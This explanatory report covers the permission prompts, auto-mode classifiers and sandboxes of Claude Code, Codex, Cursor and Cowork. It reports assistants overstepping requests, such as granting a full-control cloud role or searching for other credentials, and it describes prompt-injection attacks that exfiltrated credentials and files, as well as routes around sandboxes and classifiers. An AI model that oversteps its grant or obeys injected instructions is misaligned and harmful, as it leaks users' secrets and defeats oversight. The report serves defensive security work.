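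Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fits approval fatigue, although testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. They were working in an environment made for the study, with none of their own files at risk. They may also have assumed that a test would contain nothing harmful, or failed to recognise the danger.

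The experiment is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 93% figure, but developers protecting their own work might well do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it was making auto mode the default.

Users' permission settings are further evidence that they find the prompts burdensome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python or another general-purpose language, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

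Some developers who stop answering prompts still supervise the assistant. Anthropic found that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the assistant more often while it is working. They seem to watch where the work is going instead of judging each step. This can be sensible when mistakes are easy to reverse, as with most edits to source code, but it offers little protection against a command that sends out a key within a second of starting.

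### Letting a second model approve

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a model whose job is to decide whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a preview for customers on its Team plan, and since August the company has made it the default for more and more users. In the current version, an action passes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It ignores allow rules that would let almost any code run, because they would keep the riskiest commands from the classifier.
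2. It permits actions that only read, and edits to files in the workspace, with exceptions for sensitive places such as Claude Code's own settings.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the assistant receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

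The classifier compares each action with what the user requested. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the assistant tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. In another typical case, an assistant fails to log in to a service and starts searching the computer for other credentials.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a harmful action. It withholds the file and web contents because an attacker may have written them. A separate check scans those contents for prompt injection and warns the assistant if it finds any.

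In the version that Anthropic described in March, the classifier worked in two stages. A quick check gave a yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it objected, the model considered the action again and reasoned about it before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the whole process:

| Error | Test cases | First stage | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
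| Allowed an action that went beyond the user's request | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowed an attempt to send data out | 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from an assistant's real behaviour. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might have asked the assistant to clean up a proposed change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

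The figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since made a newer model the default and changed the rules, which may have altered the rate.

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic says auto mode is much better for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully. In March it described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In an August post it still recommended that people review important changes to production systems themselves, and the current documentation says auto mode does not guarantee safety.

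The August post adds several tests, and auto mode did well in all of them. In one, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so, like the 290 reports, it doesn't give a rate per hour of use.

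Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of all of Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permission checks bypassed. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The effect of a reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex with full access, and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic reviewer.

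Comparing actions with the user's request doesn't help if someone has tricked the user into making a harmful request. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Anthropic concluded that the reliable defences in this case were limits on which files and addresses the assistant could reach. It has since added a rule that the classifier should never approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's request. This may stop such a prompt if the classifier recognises what the command does.

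A classifier that reviews the assistant's commands doesn't tire as a user does, but it often can't tell from what it receives that a command is dangerous. It is harder to fool than a text pattern because it can follow code that the assistant wrote earlier in the session. But by default it allows the assistant to install the dependencies listed in a project's files. If one of them contains a script that reads a private key, the classifier receives the same routine install command that a user would have seen, with no sign of danger in it.

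OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which users have to turn on, considers only actions that already need approval, such as a command that has to run outside the sandbox. Everything that stays inside runs without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users with too many reviews to adjust the sandbox to fit their normal work, not to train the reviewer to approve the same requests repeatedly. With this arrangement, an install command that looks harmless still runs under the sandbox's limits, and so does any script it starts.

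## How does an operating-system sandbox limit an assistant?

An operating-system sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, so it works even when the command's text looks harmless. The harness sets the limits before the command starts, and the operating system enforces them. The sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex normally let a command write only in the project and a few other folders, and they block or filter its network connections. But by default, the command can read almost any file that the developer can. In the routine build described earlier, the malicious script could still read the developer's SSH key, but it couldn't change the shell's startup file or send the key directly to the attacker.

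### How limits pass from one program to the next

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox adds checks to these requests. The limits apply to the process that the harness starts, and every process started from it inherits them. Wiesen writes that every Codex command starts inside the sandbox and that all its descendants stay there. In the build example, the limits cover the build tool, the package manager and the dependency's script, although the model only requested the build.

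An operating-system sandbox checks system calls, so it can block a command written in a way that text-matching rules would miss. Deleting a file always requires a request to the kernel, which refuses it if the file is outside the permitted folders.

The sandbox's limits apply only to a program and the programs it starts. Background services that were already running stay outside the sandbox, and a service that accepts instructions from a sandboxed command carries them out with its own rights. Docker, which runs containers, has such a service, and Anthropic warns that letting a command contact it effectively gives the command access to the whole computer. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks Apple Events, the messages one Mac program uses to control another, because a command could use them to launch an application outside the sandbox.

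### Seatbelt on macOS

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS. The harness writes a profile that specifies which files a process may read or write and which system calls it may make, then starts the command under that profile. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that Cursor generates the profile from the workspace's settings, the company's settings and `.cursorignore`, a file in which developers list what the assistant should leave alone.

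The rules are fixed when the command starts, but macOS applies them each time the command accesses a file. A rule that protects certain files throughout the project therefore also protects copies that appear while the command is running, such as those in a second project the command downloads.

Cursor's engineers also considered Apple's App Sandbox, but they would have had to sign every program the assistant might run. Containers would have limited the assistant to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, which means that it discourages new uses and may one day remove it, but Chrome still depends on Seatbelt too.

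### Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Linux has several separate mechanisms, and each product combines them in its own way.

Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the computer's files. The harness decides which folders appear in that view and which are read-only. Bubblewrap can also put the process on a separate network with no connection to the real one. Claude Code and Codex both use it.

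This view is fixed when the process starts, so it is hard to protect a file that doesn't exist yet. Claude Code solves this for known locations by placing an empty, read-only file there while the command runs, but it can't do this for locations it doesn't know about. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the consequence for a related tool that runs all of Claude Code in one long-running sandbox. On Linux, the tool lists the files to protect once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover a project downloaded later in the session. On macOS, it would protect that project.

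Landlock lets a process restrict its own access to files, and seccomp filters the system calls that a process may make. A process can tighten these limits but can't remove them, and the programs it starts inherit them. Cursor uses the two together because seccomp can't easily filter system calls by the file they refer to. Seccomp blocks unsafe calls, while Landlock makes the files listed in `.cursorignore` unreadable. Haugland writes that finding those files is the slowest part of setting up the Linux sandbox.

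Codex adds seccomp to bubblewrap by default. In Claude Code, seccomp is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which programs use to contact services on the same machine, such as Docker. Linux users who haven't installed it may be leaving these sockets unblocked without knowing it.

### The Windows sandbox that OpenAI built

Windows had no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen's team rejected AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, because it suits applications whose needs are known in advance. Windows also offers a disposable virtual machine, but the Home edition doesn't include it, and Codex had to work on the developer's real files with their real tools. So OpenAI built a sandbox from parts of Windows' ordinary permission system.

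To limit writing, Codex creates a security identifier (SID), the kind of label that Windows uses in permissions to stand for a user or group. This SID belongs to no person. Codex gives it permission to write in the workspace, then runs commands with a restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice:

1. The account running the command must have permission to write there.
2. At least one SID on the token's own short list must also have permission.

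The short list contains the new SID, the current login session and the group called Everyone. A command can change a project file because the new SID has permission to do so. It can't change the developer's documents, because normally nothing on the list has permission to change them. But an attempt to write to a folder passes the second check if Everyone may write there, wherever the folder is. OpenAI's *Windows* advises users to correct the permissions on any such folders that Codex reports.

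Blocking the network was harder. The first version set environment variables that pointed network programs to a dead address. Many programs used them, but any program could ignore them and connect directly. Windows Firewall rules can block connections for a specific account but not for a restricted token, so Codex now creates two local accounts. Commands without network permission run under one of them, and the firewall blocks all of that account's outgoing connections.

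A separate Windows account normally can't read the developer's home folder. That restriction would have kept the developer's keys from the assistant, but it would also have broken many ordinary tasks. OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to have the same read access as the developer, so the setup lets the new accounts read the home folder and the folders where programs are installed.

Codex fixes most of this policy during setup, which requires an administrator's approval. Changing permissions later can be slow because Windows stores them on the folders, whereas on a Mac, Codex only has to generate a new profile. If the user declines the setup or company rules prevent it, Codex can fall back on a version like the first one, with weaker network control. Claude Code runs commands on Windows without a sandbox. To get one, its users, like Cursor's, have to work in WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside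 Windows.

### Why commands can read more than they can write

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write in the project, in a temporary folder and in any folders the user has added. The commands can read the whole computer except a few denied folders. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the readable part includes `~/.ssh`, where developers usually keep their SSH keys, and the file where Amazon's tools save cloud credentials.

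A sandbox can allow broader reading than writing because a build reads compilers, libraries and settings from all over the computer that are hard to list in advance, but writes to far fewer places. An unwanted write also does damage immediately, while a stolen secret is only useful to an attacker once it leaves the machine, so broad reading is much safer when the network limits hold.

For the malicious build script, the results are as follows:

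| What the script tries | No sandbox | Usual limits | Usual limits, with `~/.ssh` denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the SSH key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Change the shell's startup file | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Send data to an outside address | Succeeds | Fails unless someone has allowed the address | Fails unless someone has allowed the address |

With the usual limits, the key can still leave the computer indirectly. If the script prints the key, the harness sends it to the model's server in the next message. The script can also copy the key into a project file, which the developer may later publish without noticing the key. Denying access to the key prevents both.

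Claude Code users can deny read access to a file in two ways. A `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings blocks only shell commands, so the built-in file reader can still open the file. A `Read` deny rule in the permission settings blocks both, because Claude Code also adds these rules to the sandbox's own list. Credentials in environment variables need a separate entry, since sandboxed commands inherit the variables.

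Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to block, so the user has to name each file and variable. A newer setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, is easier to get right for files. It blocks reads from the home folder and other places where users keep files, with some exceptions, and leaves the project readable.

### How a proxy filters network connections

File limits and egress control, which limits where a process can send data, depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an assistant with open network access could send out any SSH keys it can read. If it could write to any file, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for instance by changing a startup file that the next terminal window runs outside the sandbox.

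Codex avoids the problem by giving local commands no network access until the user turns it on. But a build often has to download packages, so both products can also allow named hosts through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. In Claude Code it works as follows:

1. The sandbox removes the command's direct route to the network.
2. Claude Code runs the proxy outside the sandbox and sets environment variables that direct network programs to it.
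3. The program gives the proxy the name of the host that it wants to reach.
4. The proxy compares the name with its lists of allowed and denied hosts. The allowed list starts empty, so in Manual mode the command waits while the user decides about each new host.
5. If the host is allowed, the proxy looks up its address and connects. It normally refuses if the name leads back to the developer's own machine.

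In auto mode, the model lists the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. An approved list applies only to that command.

These environment variables resemble those in OpenAI's first Windows version, but here a program that ignores them can't connect at all. This also stops legitimate software, including most database drivers and plain SSH, even when the user has allowed the host. This setup also blocks direct requests to the domain name system, one of the routes the Nx Console malware used to send out stolen data.

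The proxy normally checks only the host's name, because the traffic is encrypted. Someone who allows `github.com` so that the assistant can download code also allows uploads to any project there, including an attacker's. The Nx Console malware also used GitHub this way. Anthropic warns that a program inside the sandbox, which supplies the host's name, may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one, a technique called domain fronting. Companies that need stronger control can replace the proxy with one that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

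Some settings remove the filter without making that obvious. In Codex's older sandbox settings, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted connections unless the user also turns on the proxy. In Claude Code, a session that bypasses permission checks allows connections to hosts that aren't on the list, unless the user has made the list strict. With the other defaults unchanged, a malicious script in that session can read the SSH key and send it anywhere, even with the sandbox on. A user who bypasses the checks may not realize this and may expect the sandbox to replace them.

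### Protecting files that later run as code

Allowing writes only inside the project isn't enough, because other programs run some of the project's files and read settings from others. Git, the program that records a project's history, runs scripts called hooks at certain points, such as before saving a new version. Code editors read settings that can start programs. If a sandboxed command changes one of these files, the developer's own Git or editor may later run the attacker's code outside the sandbox.

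All three products therefore protect certain files inside the workspace, but not the same ones:

- **Codex** makes the folders `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only. Saving a new version to the project's history requires writing to `.git`, so this has to happen outside the sandbox.
- **Claude Code** protects only the hooks and settings inside `.git`, so the assistant can still save versions. It also protects editor settings, shell startup files, the list of MCP servers, and its own settings, commands and skills (saved instructions for particular tasks). The user can't make exceptions for single files.
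- **Cursor** protects Git's hooks and settings, editor settings and most of its own `.cursor` folder. In the profile that Haugland published in February 2026, commands could still write to the subfolders for rules, commands, skills and agents.

The exception in Cursor's profile is convenient because developers often ask an assistant to write such instructions. A malicious build script could also use the exception to leave instructions for later sessions. The script would still be in the sandbox when it wrote them, but they could influence the model long after the build ended.

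### What the products do by default

The table shows the defaults described in Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 and Haugland's account from February 2026. The entry for whether Cursor's sandbox is on by default comes from the comparison earlier in the report.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On | On |
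| Reading | Whole computer, apart from a few denied folders | Almost anywhere | Files in `.cursorignore` blocked |
| Writing | Project, temporary folder, added folders | Workspace, including temporary folders | Depends on workspace and company settings |
| Network | Ask about each new host | Off | Usually needs approval |
| Tools covered | Shell commands and what they start | Shell commands and what they start | Shell commands and what they start |
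| After a refusal | Model may retry outside the sandbox, usually with approval | Codex asks for approval to go outside the sandbox | Model sees which limit applied and can request more access |

Codex varies its default sandbox settings by project and recommends read-only access for folders with no version history to restore files from. Defaults don't show how widely people use sandboxes, but Haugland reports that a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox in February 2026.

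The last row matters most for security, because a sandbox protects little if commands can easily leave it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user has to approve a retry outside the sandbox, and in auto mode the classifier decides. But if an allow rule matches the command, the retry needs no further approval. As the previous section explained, many users have saved rules that allow anything run through Python. If the sandbox stops a Python program on their computers, the program can run again with their full permissions.

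Users can prevent this retry by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn the retry back on for users who had disabled it in their personal settings.

A project's settings can still name commands to run outside the sandbox, although these need the usual approval. Claude Code ignores such entries when an administrator has disabled the retry for the whole company. If a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap, the sandbox can't start, and Claude Code runs commands without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is set to true.

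### A short configuration

Suppose a developer wants Codex to be able to change a JavaScript project and download packages from npm, but not read saved credentials. The settings below use permission profiles, which were still in beta in June 2026 and are described in OpenAI's *Permissions*.

```toml
default_permissions = "js-build"

[permissions.js-build]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.js-build.filesystem]
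"~/.ssh" = "deny"
"~/.aws" = "deny"
"~/.config/gh" = "deny"
"~/.npmrc" = "deny"

[permissions.js-build.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.js-build.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

The `extends` line bases the profile on OpenAI's built-in workspace profile, which allows writing in the project and protects Codex's own settings. A profile written from scratch might omit that protection.

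The four `deny` lines block reading and writing of SSH keys, Amazon credentials, and the saved logins for GitHub and npm. The npm login needs particular care because the profile allows connections to npm, so a script that found a publishing token there could use it immediately. A project that downloads private packages from npm may need a login, in which case the developer would have to provide a read-only token.

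The last two blocks turn on network access and allow a single host. Because the profile lists an allowed host, Codex rejects connections to all others. Without the `domains` block, commands would have full network access.

With this profile, the malicious build script can't read the SSH key, change the startup file or connect to the attacker's server. It can still read the rest of the developer's home folder, including private documents. It might also be able to send them out through the npm registry, which accepts uploads from anyone with an account. A company could prevent this by allowing connections only to its own copy of the registry, set up to refuse uploads.

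Codex ignores the whole profile if any of the settings it loads uses the older `sandbox_mode` option, so the developer should test that the profile is in effect. The `codex sandbox` command runs a chosen command under the sandbox. A simple test is to use it to list the contents of `~/.ssh` and see whether the listing fails.

### Containers and virtual machines

A process sandbox limits the rights of programs that run on the developer's normal system, while containers and virtual machines give the assistant a separate system to work in.

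| Boundary | What it shares with the computer | What it has of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, installed programs, all files that the policy leaves open | Little or nothing |
| Container | Kernel, folders that the user makes visible inside it | Files, installed programs |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, folders that the user shares with it | Kernel, files, installed programs |

A new container or virtual machine contains none of the developer's keys, so nobody has to list them in a policy. How much this helps depends on which of the computer's folders the user shares with it. Process sandboxes and containers share the computer's kernel, so an attacker who knows of a flaw in the kernel may be able to use it to get a program out. To escape a virtual machine, the attacker would also need a flaw in the software that separates it from the computer.

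Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it, so Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. Running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine can cover them too. Anthropic also offers a program that puts all of Claude Code in a single Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox, though it describes the program as a beta whose settings format may change.

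Developers can run the normal sandbox inside a container as a second limit, but containers often don't allow the operations that bubblewrap needs. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for such containers, and Anthropic advises using it only if the container already provides enough protection. Without an inner sandbox, a malicious project can take anything in the container. OpenAI points out that this includes Codex's own login.

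### What stays exposed inside the boundary

Programs inside any sandbox can still misuse whatever it lets them reach. This usually includes the project's source code, its `.env` file, any credentials in inherited environment variables and every allowed host. A sandbox also doesn't change what the harness sends to the model's provider.

In more than half of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues examined, the harm was confined to the project. A sandbox that lets the assistant edit the project would generally have allowed the actions that caused it. Saving versions in Git can limit the loss. Codex's sandbox makes the project's Git history read-only, so a command that deletes the working files can't also delete the saved versions, and OpenAI advises developers to save versions often. Claude Code's sandbox leaves most of the history writable, so its users need a copy on another machine.

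Code edited inside the sandbox can later run outside it. A malicious script can't change a protected Git hook, but it can change a test or a build file, because editing these is part of the assistant's normal work. If the developer then runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, the changed code runs with all of the developer's permissions. Developers can avoid this by reviewing the changes first or by running the project's code only inside the sandbox.

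## How can shared folders and attachments be restricted?

The safest way to share a document with an assistant is to give it a copy, because nothing it does to the copy affects the original. Sharing a folder gives the assistant access to every file in it, including those added later, and often lets the assistant change or delete them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, can reach only the folders that a user connects, and some versions can make a folder read-only. But these limits apply to paths and don't filter what the documents contain. In two cases from 2026, text in a file led one assistant to upload confidential documents and another to try to install malware.

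### Three ways to hand over a file

A user can copy a file into the session, or give access to a single file in its original location or to a whole folder. All three may start with the same file-selection window, so the difference isn't always obvious.

| | Copy in the session | Single file in its original place | Whole folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The copy | That file | Everything in the folder and its subfolders, including later additions |
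| Changing | Only the copy | The original, if the grant includes writing | The originals, unless the grant is read-only |
| Deleting | Only the copy | Depends on the application | The originals, unless something blocks deletion |
| End of access | When the copy is gone from the session's storage | When the application gives up or loses the grant | When the user disconnects the folder |

Deleting an original file doesn't remove its copy from the session, so the copy can remain after it is no longer needed. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a task disappears from the history as soon as the user deletes it, and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. When a company runs Anthropic's desktop app with a third-party model provider, such as Amazon or Google, uploads and finished tasks stay on the computer indefinitely unless an administrator sets a retention period.

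Having the user choose a file restricts an application only if it couldn't already read other files. On a Mac, an application confined by Apple's App Sandbox gains access to the chosen file and normally loses that access when it quits, unless it has saved the permission. A coding assistant in a terminal can usually read the whole home folder already, so choosing a file only points the model to that file. Many chat applications use the file selection window only to upload a copy of the file.

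Access to a folder is harder to judge because the folder's contents can change. A user may connect a folder of harmless notes in March and save a tax return there in April. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises users to connect only the folders a task needs and to keep financial records, passwords and personal documents out of them.

### Where Cowork handles files

Cowork does tasks such as renaming files and preparing reports, often for people who have never used a command line. Anthropic decided it couldn't expect these users to judge shell commands, so it built a fixed boundary around the assistant.

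The first version ran entirely in a virtual machine on the user's computer. It mounted only the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, so nothing else on the computer was visible inside the virtual machine. Credentials stayed outside, in the computer's keychain. Anthropic has since changed this design twice.

| Version | The harness | Shell commands and code | Tools that read and write local files |
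|---|---|---|---|
| First version, early 2026 | Virtual machine on the computer | The same virtual machine | The same virtual machine |
| Local sessions, by June 2026 | Directly on the computer | Virtual machine on the computer | Directly on the computer |
| Cloud sessions, the default by October 2026 | Anthropic's servers | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | Desktop app on the computer |

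The first change moved the harness outside the virtual machine, so Cowork can still answer and help the user find the fault if the virtual machine fails to start. Previously, it couldn't respond at all when this happened. Anthropic says the change reduced security only minimally because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the assistant runs.

That argument applies better to shell commands than to the file tools. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says that file reads and writes now happen directly on the computer, where the application's permission system enforces the folder limits. An error in those checks could expose files that the first version never made visible. Administrators of third-party deployments can require the full virtual machine again, which Anthropic describes as stronger isolation with slower file access.

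The virtual machine also keeps out a company's own security software. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

### How a cloud session reaches a local folder

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, new tasks on the Pro and Max plans have run in the cloud since 6 October 2026. Administrators on Anthropic's plans for organisations can turn off cloud sessions and keep local ones.

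When a cloud session needs a local file, Anthropic's servers send the request to the Claude Desktop app on the user's computer. Cowork checks the request against the user's permissions, and the app can reach only the folders the user has connected. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says the session can't reach the computer if the app is offline, and that the contents of any file the assistant opens go to Anthropic's servers for processing.

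When a session ends, Anthropic destroys the cloud sandbox and any working files the assistant hasn't returned to the user. Changes to the connected folder remain, because that folder is on the user's computer. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* advises users to save what they want to keep.

Users can control the same session from a phone or a browser, so somebody who takes over the account might be able to reach the connected folders while the desktop app is open. Organisations can reduce this risk by requiring a registered device and a recent sign-in for Anthropic's cloud sessions.

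Folder limits don't cover everything Cowork can use. Local MCP servers run with the same permissions as any other program on the computer, so they may open files anywhere the user can. Cowork can also control the screen by clicking and typing, and Anthropic warns that no sandbox separates the assistant from what is on the screen. An administrator can turn off local MCP servers, which, according to Anthropic, leaves cloud sessions with only the folder-limited file tools on that computer.

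### What read-only and no-delete modes prevent

Anthropic lists three modes for a folder that Cowork mounts: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion.

Read-only access is enough for most reviews. The assistant can compare contracts or search a log without being able to damage them, and it can't leave instructions in the folder for a later session. But read-only access doesn't stop the contents from reaching the model's provider, or anyone else if the session can send data elsewhere.

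A mode without deletion offers less protection than its name suggests, because an assistant may still be able to replace a report's text with an empty page. In Zhong and colleagues' collection of mishaps, assistants overwrote or wrongly changed files slightly more often than they deleted them. A backup or a version history protects against both deletion and unwanted changes.

Cowork also asks users before permanently deleting any file, even if they have chosen to skip all other approvals. A scheduled task may run when nobody is there to answer, so it can reuse an earlier approval. In third-party deployments, approval to delete files in a folder lasts 30 days by default.

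Administrators can use the `allowedWorkspaceFolders` setting to restrict which folders users can connect. Anthropic's standard desktop app doesn't restrict folders by default. In a third-party deployment, an empty list prevents users from connecting any folder.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* described full read and write access within any folder a user attached. Administrators of third-party deployments can now mark a folder on the list as read-only. The only other option is read-write, so they can't use the list to allow writing but prevent deletion.

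The same setting protects less in the desktop app's coding sessions, where a read-only entry stops the built-in file tools from changing the folder, but shell commands on the same computer can still change it. On Windows, the list doesn't restrict those commands at all. Anthropic tells administrators to use the operating system's own permissions for folders that must not change.

Anthropic also warns administrators not to list a user's home folder, because it holds SSH keys and shell startup files. Marking it read-only would leave the keys readable.

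### Why a harness must resolve links before checking a path

Suppose an assistant may use only the folder `/work/review`, and `notes` in that folder is a symbolic link to a private key elsewhere on the computer. If the harness checks only the text of the path, it accepts `/work/review/notes` because the path begins with the permitted folder. The operating system then follows the link and opens the key.

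The harness therefore has to resolve the path first, following every link to find the file's real location. It can then compare that location with the permitted folders and refuse access if the file is outside them. Anthropic describes this order as a requirement for Cowork, and its folder list for administrators works the same way. Resolving the path also handles `..`, which stands for the folder above and could otherwise lead out of the permitted one.

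The check can still fail if the harness compares only the first characters of the paths, because it would then treat `/work/review-old` as part of `/work/review`. It can also fail if another program replaces the link after the check, so the harness must open the same file that it checked.

If a path check misses a link to a key outside the workspace, a file tool running directly on the computer can reach the key, but one running in a virtual machine that contains only the workspace can't. Correct path checks therefore became more important when Cowork moved to file tools that run directly on the computer.

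### Containers, MCP servers and local model runners

With Docker, a user can mount a single file or folder in a container. Programs in the container can change the original files unless the user makes the mount read-only. The kernel enforces these limits on every program in the container. A symbolic link in the mounted folder leads to a path inside the container, so it doesn't expose a file that the user didn't mount.

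An MCP file server usually enforces its own limit on which folders it can reach. For example, the directory site Glama shows that `rust-mcp-filesystem` receives a list of allowed folders when it starts, and requests to it should stay within them. But the server runs with the user's permissions, so the limit is only as reliable as the server's path checks. The list also doesn't restrict a shell or a second MCP server in the same session.

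LM Studio, which runs models on the user's own computer, puts the text of a short attached document into the prompt. If the document is long, it searches for relevant passages and gives the model only those. Attaching a document doesn't give the model access to the document's folder. If the user adds an MCP server, though, the model can request that server's tools. LM Studio asks the user for confirmation before running them unless the user has told it not to.

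When a model running in Ollama makes a tool call to read a file, Ollama returns the request to the program that is using Ollama, and that program decides whether to open the file. A user who connects a coding assistant to Ollama therefore has to restrict file access in the coding assistant.

### Folder permissions in macOS and Windows

macOS asks for the user's consent before an application opens files in Desktop, Documents or Downloads. These permissions belong to applications and cover a whole folder. A program that starts in a terminal normally relies on the terminal's permission, so a developer who once allowed the terminal to use Documents has usually allowed an assistant there as well. The user can't make the permission read-only. It also doesn't protect `~/.ssh`, which lies outside those folders.

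Microsoft has tested a way to run AI agents in Windows 11 under their own accounts. These agents have to request access to the user's personal folders, including Desktop, Documents and Downloads. In the December 2025 preview, users could only grant or deny access to all six personal folders together, so they couldn't share Documents and withhold Downloads. This setup applies only to agents built for it, and an ordinary assistant in a terminal still runs under the user's account.

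Both systems can stop an application from reading personal folders it has no reason to open, but neither lets a user share only two documents from a folder of several hundred, which is a common need at work.

### Synchronised and network folders

A synchronisation service copies changes to a user's other devices, and often to other people's. If an assistant deletes a file from a shared folder, the service may remove it from every colleague's computer within seconds. The file can usually be restored from the service's recycle bin or version history if somebody notices the deletion in time.

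These safeguards can fail when a file has not yet reached the server. Google Drive can mirror folders, which means it keeps full copies of them on the computer. Google warns on its help pages, as quoted by the marketing agency Green Flag Digital, that deleting a mirrored folder before the uploads finish loses the files that have not been synchronised.

An outsider who is allowed to add documents to a shared folder can also cause harm, by putting text there that a colleague's assistant later reads. Anthropic had a similar problem after the security exercise in which an employee ran a malicious prompt. Staff posted the prompt on Slack to discuss it, then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent read it.

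Network drives raise the same concerns, and product updates can widen access to them. In July 2026, shell commands in third-party deployments of Cowork couldn't reach network drives on Windows. They can now reach a drive if the user attaches a folder on it and the drive was available when the virtual machine started. Only the user can attach such a folder, and Anthropic treats this restriction as a security boundary. On a Mac, the app treats network drives as local folders.

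A person working alone on a shared document can avoid most of this risk by copying it to a folder that isn't synchronised, reviewing the assistant's changes there, and putting the finished version back themselves. This keeps a mistake on one computer, but it is slower, and awkward when several people are editing at once.

### Attachments can carry instructions

A user who attaches a file has chosen to let the assistant read it, but may not have written the file or read all of it. Any attachment from an outside source can contain prompt injection, so an assistant should treat its text as information about the task and not as instructions.

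Models often resist injected instructions. Anthropic reports that on a test by the company Gray Swan, single attempts to inject instructions into Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and the rate rose to 5% to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. An attacker who can send many documents, or the same document to many people, doesn't need a high success rate.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor described an attack on it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In the attack, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents, then uploads another document that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for an analysis, Cowork sends one of the confidential files to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval at any point.

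The virtual machine blocked connections to most addresses but allowed Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to run and which also accepts file uploads. The filter checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. PromptArmor showed the attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and in another scenario on Opus 4.5. Researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

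Anthropic later added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with the session's own token, so an upload with an attacker's key now fails. The company also concluded that approving a domain, such as GitHub's, means approving everything a program can do there, including uploads.

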